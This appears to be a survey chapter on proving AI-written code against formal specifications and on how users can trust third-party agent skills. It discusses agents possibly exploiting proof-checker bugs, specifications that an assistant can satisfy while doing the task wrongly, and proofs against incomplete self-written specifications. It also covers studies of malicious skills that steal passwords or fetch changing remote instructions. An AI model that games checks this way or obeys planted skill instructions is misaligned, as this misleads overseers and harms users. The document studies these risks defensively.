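A proof checker can be wrong. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

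One safeguard is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

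A valid proof can also prove something other than what the reader cares about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that the code passed the checker could easily have assumed that it did.

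### A specification for filing

The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement that experts had examined. A user who wants an assistant to tidy a folder of documents would have to write a formal statement of that task.

Suppose the user wants the assistant never to delete a file and to leave each file in exactly one folder. Let *F* be the set of files before the assistant starts and *F*′ the set when it finishes. The specification has two conditions:

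1. *F* ⊆ *F*′, meaning that every file that existed before still exists.
2. For every file *f* in *F*′, exactly one folder contains *f*.

Suppose also that every file starts in exactly one folder, and that the assistant can change things only through the command *move*(*f*, *d*), which takes file *f* out of its folder and puts it in folder *d*. Then a move destroys no files. The file it moves leaves one folder and enters one, and every other file stays where it is. So if both conditions hold before a move, they hold after it, and therefore after any number of moves.

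The proof does not depend on how the assistant chooses the file or the folder. A language model can make those choices, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly. The user therefore needs a proof only about the small program that carries out the moves the model chooses.

But an assistant that moves every file into a single folder called Misc also meets this specification. Twenty files can be arranged in 5 folders in 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) ways, and all of them satisfy both conditions. The specification prevents the assistant from losing a file but doesn't restrict which folder each file goes in, and choosing the right folder was the point of the task.

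The user could add a condition that all invoices go in the Invoices folder. A proof would then need a formal definition of an invoice. If the definition is any file with "invoice" in its name, the assistant can meet the condition and still leave a plumber's bill called scan_0412.pdf somewhere else. The user would recognise the bill as an invoice at once, but would find it hard to write a definition that gets every such case right.

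The proof also depends on an accurate description of the *move* command. On many computers, moving a file into a folder can overwrite a file there with the same name. If the description leaves this out, the proof is still valid, but the user can lose a file. Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same weakness.

### Models that write code and prove it

In 2025, language models could rarely prove that a program met its specification. *Verina* (2025) tested them on 189 small programming tasks in Lean, and the best models proved only 3.2% in one attempt. *Aristotle Learns to Code*, published by Harmonic, reports that by December the company's specialised system, Aristotle, had settled 96.8% of the tasks by proving that 160 of the programs met their specifications and that 23 did not.

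One of the 23 was a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. According to a comment in the specification, the results should be in order of decreasing frequency. The formal condition also required equally frequent numbers to appear in the order in which they first occurred. Aristotle found that the program broke this condition on the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4. Harmonic considers the condition wrong, rather than the program. A failed proof can therefore expose a mistake in a specification, but someone still has to decide whether to correct the specification or the program.

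General-purpose models have improved quickly too. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) automatically translated 159 programs from Rust, a widely used programming language, into Lean and wrote a specification for each by hand. With up to 100 tool uses per program, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, while the earlier Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% with the same limit. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%. However, Opus 5.5 proved only half of the larger programs correct. The translation also treats decimal numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a proof can miss rounding errors.

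These results depend on people having written the specifications. When a model has to write its own, it can prove its program correct against a specification that leaves out part of the task. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 400 tasks in four programming languages. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1% passed with a specification that covered the whole task, so more than a third of the verified programs had incomplete specifications. In the most extreme case, a model that could revise its code after failed checks got 86 of 100 C programs through verification, but only 17 of those had complete specifications.

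| Test | Who wrote the specifications | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *Verina*, models of early 2025 | People | 3.2% proved |
| *Verina*, Aristotle, December 2025 | People | 84.7% proved, 12.2% disproved |
| *VeriContest*, May 2026 | The model | 6.8% |
| Qian and colleagues, September 2026 | The model | 65.5% |
| Li and Wang, November 2026 | People | 73.0% |

The tests differ in difficulty and in the tools available to the models, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. *VeriContest* (2026) used problems from programming competitions. The best model it tested solved 97.5% of them with ordinary code, but produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 6.8%.

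In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good specification helps. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix 500 real faults reported in public software, and its fixes passed all the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. A panel of AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the correct one. Only 58.2% of the faults had a fix that also passed this check. For about 27 of every 100 faults, then, the model's fix passed every test but was still wrong somewhere.

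When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of fixes that passed the tests rose to about 95%, and nearly all of those also passed verification. Only a minority of the gain came from the specification showing which part of the software to change. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed described some functions correctly but left out others that the fix had to cover.

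People make similar mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems with specifications written by specialists. Although the problems came with written descriptions and examples, the paper reports that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every one of these findings. The best result in the original evaluation was one complete success in 161. On problems without these faults, newer AI agents succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases.

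### Checking a specification against what the user meant

No computer can complete this check alone, because nothing outside the user's head records exactly what the user wants. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of the 2, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove both, giving 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and a model could write a program for either and prove that it matches that reading.

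A system called TiCoder deals with this by asking the user about examples. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For the list above, a single answer would rule out every program that follows the other reading. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The improvement is large, though the study was small and used standard programming problems. The developers could answer such questions without reading formal logic.

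A computer can also test whether a specification is too weak. It takes an input with a known correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification still accepts it. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automated test found that an empty result always satisfied it. The same method would show that the filing specification is also too weak. If the user's tax return belongs in Taxes and the computer moves it to Holiday Photos, both conditions still hold.

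In *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration*, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi (2022) show people what a specification allows by running examples. They had written a specification for a robot that collects boxes on a grid of 36 cells and must drop them only in one corner. They accidentally typed "and" where they meant "or". The robot then had to keep its box only when it was outside both the first row and the first column, so it could drop the box in any of the 11 cells in that row or column.

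Their tool builds a controller from the specification and picks a short set of runs that together include every possible pair of values for any two variables, such as the robot's speed and whether it is carrying a box. For the robot, 21 runs with 46 states in total were enough, although the controller had more than 8,000 possible states. One run showed the robot dropping a box in the wrong cell. Another showed it carrying a box at top speed, which revealed a different kind of mistake. The specification matched what its writers intended, but they had not known that boxes fall off at that speed.

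Students who used the tool on their own specifications also found faults they had missed, including a car that crossed a junction on a red light. The tool can choose which runs to show, but a person has to watch them and notice what is wrong. Hall's sound scenario generalisation also relies on the user's judgement, but the user judges general rules instead of examples.

### How much proof can cover

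Some researchers expect AI to make proof practical for everyday software. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of zlib, a widely used data-compression program. He reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real software projects with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes AI systems completing proofs about cryptographic code that is already in use.

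These examples show that AI can now do much of the human work that proof used to require. They involve software whose requirements are fairly easy to state mathematically, but even there the statement can leave out something important. The zlib theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it. Syme's agents also wrote their own specifications, and the number of theorems doesn't show how much of the software's intended behaviour they cover.

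The opposing argument is that most of what people ask of an assistant has no formal specification. Suppose a user wants to decline a friend's wedding invitation tactfully. It is easy to check that the reply contains an apology and is under 100 words, but a cold and hurtful letter could meet both conditions. The user could instead define a tactful reply as one that a second language model approves. A proof could then establish that the second model had approved the letter, but the user would still need a reason to trust that model's judgement of tact.

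The evidence for this side also comes mainly from software. Ma and colleagues tried their method on 266 larger programming tasks. For 22 of them, they could not produce a usable specification in any of three verification systems, mostly because the task was to rename or reorganise code without changing its results. These failures and the errors in CLEVER show that specifications are hard to write even for programmers. None of these studies covers mail, calendars or shopping, so the claim about most assistant tasks rests on examples like the wedding reply rather than a count.

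Many tasks also have parts that a user can specify and parts that they can't. For the wedding reply, the user could require the assistant to send the letter only to the friend, only once, and only in the exact wording the user approved. A proof about the program that sends mail could guarantee all three, whichever model wrote the letter. The user would still have to read the draft to judge its tone.

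## Relying on the word of others for shared knowledge

Few people who download a skill will prove anything about it, and many won't read it. They rely on what others tell them. The marketplace listing describes the skill as filing expense claims or booking trains, and comments, badges and download counts suggest that other people have found it safe or useful. Philosophers call this kind of evidence *testimony* and disagree about when it is reasonable to believe it.

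### When to take someone's word

David Hume argued in 1748 that people have good reason to believe witnesses only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. According to this view, called *reductionism*, a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker is reliable. Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that people naturally tend to believe what they hear, and that children could learn very little otherwise. His view developed into *anti-reductionism*, according to which a person may believe what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it.

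For skills, the two views lead to similar advice, because users have reasons for doubt. Some people who list skills in marketplaces are insincere, and others are honestly mistaken. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. ChatGPT's plugins, an earlier way to extend an assistant, had to pass one. A single approval can also give a skill lasting permissions, so believing one false listing can do harm for months.

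Honest authors can also be wrong about whether their skills help. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect. The benchmark used only ten paired tests per skill, so it could easily have missed small benefits. Still, a user who picks a skill at random has little reason to assume it will improve the assistant's work.

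### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice doesn't know enough to settle the question directly, but can consider the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. Someone choosing between two skills for filing expense claims is in a similar position.

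A novice may not be able to follow an expert's argument but can notice whether the expert answers objections. If a skill's author explains which receipts the skill can't handle and responds to fault reports with specific corrections, that is some evidence of competence. However, a language model can write convincing documentation for a bad skill.

Authors often describe their own skills incompletely. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Authors can list the tools that a skill may use without asking permission, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header included this information. In 59% of those 770, the author understated what the skill's files could do.

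Additional experts who agree with a claim add evidence for it only if they judge it at least partly independently of the others. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong.

The same applies to scanners, programs that search skills for signs of danger. Suppose a scanner passes 90% of harmless skills and 20% of harmful ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a skill is harmless by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If a second scanner has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a pass from it multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, for a total of about 20. If the second scanner only repeats the first one's result, the total stays at 4.5.

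Users often can't compare what different scanners report about a skill. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) found usable reports from all four scanners it studied for only 386 of 1,082 skills that seemed to be listed on two marketplaces.

A person may flag a skill that every scanner has passed. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, which runs three scanners. Two annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that people would flag 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A flag meant that a skill deserved human review, a much lower bar than malice. The estimate applies to a pool of 276 skills, not all of ClawHub.

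**Credentials.** Degrees and professional licences are judgements by other experts about someone's competence. The closest equivalent for a skill is a "verified" badge, whose value depends on what the verifier did. NVIDIA, for example, uses "verified" for skills that it has catalogued, scanned, evaluated on a set of tasks, signed and documented. Another marketplace could give a similar badge to anyone who confirms an email address.

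A hotel chain might publish an excellent booking skill that slightly favours its own hotels. Companies that vet skills have interests too. Snyk, which published one of the studies of malicious skills, also makes a scanner, so alarming figures are good for its business. Its methods therefore deserve a close look, though this conflict of interest doesn't make its findings false.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, a user can check whether an author's earlier skills put the right amounts on expense forms.

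Download counts are a poor guide to whether a skill can be trusted. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) warn in the Snyk study *Technical Report* that people can inflate the counts, and that many malicious skills had significant counts before marketplaces removed them. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a malicious campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

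Two studies of popular skills report very different results, but they covered different marketplaces and set different standards. Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of popular ClawHub skills failed its audit. In the first stage of that audit alone, any one of several checks can block a skill, while Snyk's figure counts only the most serious category of problem. Neither result shows that popularity makes a skill safe.

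### What each signal establishes

Marketplaces condense this evidence into a few signals. One is the *content hash*, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file or folder of any size. Changing even one letter almost certainly produces a different string. If a skill's hash matches the one a reviewer recorded, the user has the same files as the reviewer.

| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
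|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whoever holds a certain key endorsed these files | Whether the signer examined them, and how well |
| Scan | The files matched no pattern the scanner treats as bad | Unfamiliar dangers, and whether the skill works |
| Rating | Some users were satisfied | Whether they wanted the same thing, or noticed mistakes |
| Review | Someone read the skill | How carefully, and what they were looking for |
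| Content hash | The files have not changed since someone recorded the hash | Whether they were any good then |

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that a signature proves only that a skill is the one someone signed, not that it is safe. NVIDIA therefore treats scanning for danger, evaluating usefulness and signing as solutions to separate problems.

Even all five signals together don't show that a skill does what a particular user wants. The expense skill that charges every dinner to the client, as its author's firm requires, could earn all five, though it is the wrong skill for someone at another firm. Its author can sign it honestly, a scanner finds nothing dangerous, colleagues at the firm give it five stars, a reviewer sees no fault, and the hash shows that nobody has altered it.

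Some of the signals are often missing. Of the 65,175 ClawHub listings that Xiong and Zhang examined in June 2026, 78% had no stars and no comments. In one study, security researchers needed 15 to 30 minutes to review each skill. At that rate, reviewing every ClawHub listing once would take one person between 8 and 16 years of full-time work. The number of listings had also almost doubled in the previous three months.

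### How many skills are dangerous

Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from less than 1% to more than 40%. Two studies with several authors in common, which examined the same two marketplaces about a month apart, show how such differences can arise.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use. They searched the text and scripts for 14 patterns associated with security problems, and had a language model judge the suspicious cases in context. They found at least one of the patterns in 26.1% of the skills, and 5.2% had a pattern they considered a strong sign of malicious intent.

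To test the method, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. They agreed with 86.7% of the method's flags, and the method found 82.5% of the skills they labelled vulnerable. If these rates hold for the whole collection, about 7,045 of the 8,126 flagged skills were vulnerable, and the true total was about 7,045/0.825 ≈ 8,540, or 27% of the collection. This total is close to the number flagged because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a range of 23 to 30%, so "about a quarter" is a reasonable estimate of the share of skills that are vulnerable by their definition.

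That broad sense covers malicious code, careless code, and anything that could enable harm, such as asking for more access than the skill needs or not specifying a fixed version of another program it uses. The 5.2% figure is also based on patterns rather than evidence of what an author intended.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) used a stricter standard. The researchers started with 98,380 skills, picked out 4,287 with suspicious patterns, and recorded what each of these did when run in an isolated environment containing fake passwords. Two researchers then examined each of the 762 cases of suspicious behavior and confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

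The share of skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues considered probably malicious is more than thirty times the 0.16% confirmed by running them. Many skills contain something that looks dangerous, but few did anything malicious when researchers ran them. The 0.16% is a lower bound, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share holds for the rest, they missed about 78 attacks in all, and the total is roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained code that waits for a condition the test never met, and the study doesn't establish how many of those were harmful. The researchers also did not run the 94,093 skills that had no suspicious pattern.

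Other counts of confirmed cases are also low. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, about 0.3% of the collection. Of these, 262 came from three marketplaces that already ran or claimed to run security checks. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a higher rate on ClawHub, confirming 76 of 3,984 skills as malicious, or 1.9%, though they did not have time to check everything they had flagged.

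A few prolific attackers can change such figures considerably. One attacker produced 54% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it collected came mostly from a few large campaigns. A count taken just after such a campaign will be much higher than one taken after the marketplace has removed the malicious skills.

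#### Looking at the whole repository

Many alarming skills have an innocent explanation. A skill that reads a password looks dangerous but is normal if it belongs to a password manager. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that scanners raised critical findings about 11 of the skills. Eight of those 11 named a password-like setting in their own headers, which the library treats as a common false alarm when a skill uses its own key to call its own service. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the main files of 138,133 skills for risk, and the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

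Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills and found that individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Many skills sit in a *repository*, a public folder that holds a software project's code and documentation. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository, using only skills that two of the tools had both rated high-risk. A language model assessed whether each skill fitted the rest of the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

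This 0.52% is a share of flagged pairs, so it can't be compared with the 0.16% of all skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The figure also measures how a project looks, and an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a harmful skill. The model saw only short extracts from each repository. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but by the formula for clean runs, that result is compatible with up to 15% being harmful. The study is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but weaker evidence about how many skills are malicious.

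| Study | Skills | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Pattern search and language model | 26.1% with a vulnerability pattern, 5.2% with signs of malice |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Running 4,287 suspicious skills | 0.16% confirmed malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Scanner, with some manual checks | 13.4% with a critical problem, 1.9% confirmed malicious |
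| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Several scanners, then repository context | 3.8–41.9% flagged; 0.52% of a flagged sample still suspicious |

#### What a scanner's result is worth

Because malicious skills are rare, a scanner's passes can be much more reliable than its alarms. In tests for *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), one scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. At the same error rates, if 160 of 100,000 skills were malicious, it would flag 146 of them along with about 54,900 harmless skills, so about one alarm in 377 would be correct. Of the roughly 44,900 skills it passed, 14 would be malicious, or about one in 3,200, compared with one in 625 before the scan.

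A pass from this scanner would therefore cut the user's risk to about a fifth of what it was. An alarm would be weak evidence that a skill was malicious, but a user with several skills to choose from could pick one that passed. However, people who see so many false alarms may also ignore a real one.

A skill can also be dangerous without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues judged about one listing in twenty to be a threat, but seven in ten had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading passwords. If an honest author makes a mistake in such a skill, or the assistant misapplies it, the user can lose files or money. Limiting what the assistant may do while using a skill reduces this risk whether or not the author is honest.

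### Trusting one version

A check covers only the files examined, but authors revise skills. In Xiong and Zhang's study, 41% of the ClawHub listings had more than one version. Several proposals therefore tie trust to a single version. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, a proof of publication applies to one version of a resource, and software must check the hashes again each time it retrieves the resource. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that covers all of an agent's skills. If any skill changes, the combined hash no longer matches and the agent loses its access.

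This prevents an author from earning a good reputation with one version and then replacing that version with another. It also protects users when a skill gets a new owner. Some marketplaces link to the author's repository instead of storing the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose links led to seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files directly.

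A matching hash does not guarantee matching behaviour, though. Destefanis warns that a skill may fetch instructions from a website, which can change after the user has come to trust the skill. The hash would still match because it covers the website's address, not its content. Snyk's scanner found this dependence on outside content in 2.9% of ClawHub skills. When a tool's code is secret, the certificate in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* covers only the tool's public description, so the company can change the tool without changing the hash.

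The certificate also excludes the agent's memory and the user's preferences, so that it doesn't expire every time the agent learns something. But notes in memory alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much more willing to write harmful code, and the hashes of its skills could have stayed the same throughout.

A user who stays with one version also misses corrections. If an author fixes a currency error in the expense skill, the old version will keep making it. Destefanis advises people to read a third-party skill in full before using it, including its scripts and anything it links to. For an update, the user could read only the changed lines and repeat a few saved tests, which takes much less time.

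### Agents that learn whom to ask

*Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) describes how agents built by Maes's group at MIT could ask one another for advice and learn which sources were good. After receiving advice, an agent watched what its own user did. It trusted the adviser more if the adviser had predicted this correctly, and less if it had not. When answers conflicted, the agent considered both its trust in each source and that source's confidence.

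Suppose one agent suggests archiving a message, with confidence 0.9, and another suggests replying to it, with confidence 0.6. If the user's agent trusts the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.8, archiving scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and replying scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the user's agent suggests replying.

This is close to what Hume thought people should do, since the agent relies on its own experience of each informant. The trust score also measures how well a source predicts what this particular user wants, which a star rating doesn't. A colleague's agent may be excellent for its owner but useless for someone with different habits, and the trust score will come to reflect that.

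The method needs a series of small decisions whose results the agent can observe. People often choose a skill only once, and its first serious mistake may do a lot of damage. An attacker could also give good advice until a valuable opportunity to cheat came along. The 1994 agents faced less risk because another agent's answer was only a suggestion, whereas a skill can contain scripts that run on the user's computer.

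Hall's method of guarded execution suggests a way to divide the work of checking a shared behaviour. Suppose someone shares the ticket-buying program along with the rules they approved for it. The proof that each rule correctly describes the program is valid for everyone, and a new user's computer can check it. But the approvals express the first user's wishes, so someone who would never pay $95 for a concert has to reject that rule, however many other people have accepted it. A new user could still start from the written rules instead of waiting for each situation to arise.

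More recent proposals for communication between agents rely on signatures. In *InterSAGE* (2026), an agent presents a signed credential for each of its skills, which other agents can trace back to an issuer they recognise. *InterSAGE* argues that this prevents agents from advertising abilities they don't have. That is true only if issuers test the abilities before they sign, because otherwise a credential shows only that the issuer vouched for the agent.

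### Who vets the vetter?

Every method that relies on someone else's check faces the same objection. A user who can't judge a skill and relies on a reviewer needs a reason to trust the reviewer. If that reason is a badge from another organisation, the user needs a reason to trust that organisation too, and so on.

Software can end the chain with a fixed list of signers. In Metere's system, the assistant accepts a skill only if someone on the list has signed it, and each signer has a limit on what they may approve. The owner locks the list before the assistant reads anything from outside, so a downloaded skill can't add its own author. The list gives no evidence that the signers are competent, so whoever wrote it had to judge that on other grounds.

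One such ground is that the user already depends on the assistant's developer, and is exposed to its mistakes and dishonesty. If the same developer also reviews skills, relying on those reviews adds no new party who could betray the user. The developer may still review skills badly, so the user also needs evidence of how well it reviews them. Researchers can provide this evidence without relying on another authority by planting faulty skills among good ones and counting how many a reviewer catches, as the study of ClawHub's scanners did with skills that people had judged independently.

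The chain can also end in a calculation that anyone can repeat. Chettupalli and Dingari designed an exam that tests whether a skill improves an assistant's results:

1. The author submits the skill, and a public log records its hash.
2. The examiner chooses a secret number and records a commitment to it, along with the rules of the exam. The test tasks depend on this number and on a public random number that doesn't exist yet, so neither the author nor the examiner can choose convenient tasks.
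3. The assistant attempts each task with and without the skill, and a program checks the results.
4. A statistical test decides whether the skill passes. The examiner then publishes the secret number and the records, and anyone can recompute the decision.

The test works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the examiner starts with a stake of 1, and the skill passes if the stake reaches 20. The stake grows by a quarter whenever the assistant succeeds at a task with the skill but fails without it, shrinks by a quarter when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. If the skill makes no difference, gains and losses are equally likely, so the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Fourteen gains without a loss would be enough to pass, since 1.25¹⁴ is about 22.7. The examiner can check the results after every task and stop at any time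 without raising the risk of passing a useless skill above 5%.

An author could still keep submitting slightly different versions until one passed by luck. In a simulation, a useless skill that got 20 attempts passed 42.4% of the time when each exam was judged separately. Making the standard stricter with each attempt reduced this to 2.4%.

Chettupalli and Dingari tried the exam with two models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, both of the skills they had written to be helpful passed, after 28 and 52 tasks, and skills with wrong instructions failed. Three skills by other authors passed with both models. One "placebo", a skill meant to have no effect, also passed, but it turned out to improve the results.

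The exam reduces how much a user has to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it. A dishonest examiner could leak the secret number to the author. The user also has to trust whoever writes the tasks and the program that checks them. The result applies only to one version of a skill, used with one assistant as it was during the exam. Most importantly, the tasks may not resemble the user's own. For example, the skill that charges every dinner to the client would pass an exam made up of expense claims from the author's firm.

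The people who vet a skill can't know every user's circumstances, so users have to do the last check themselves. This check can be small if others have already done theirs. For example, someone with an expense skill that has been signed, scanned and tested could run it on copies of five old claims, including a dinner that their employer paid for, and compare the results with what they submitted.
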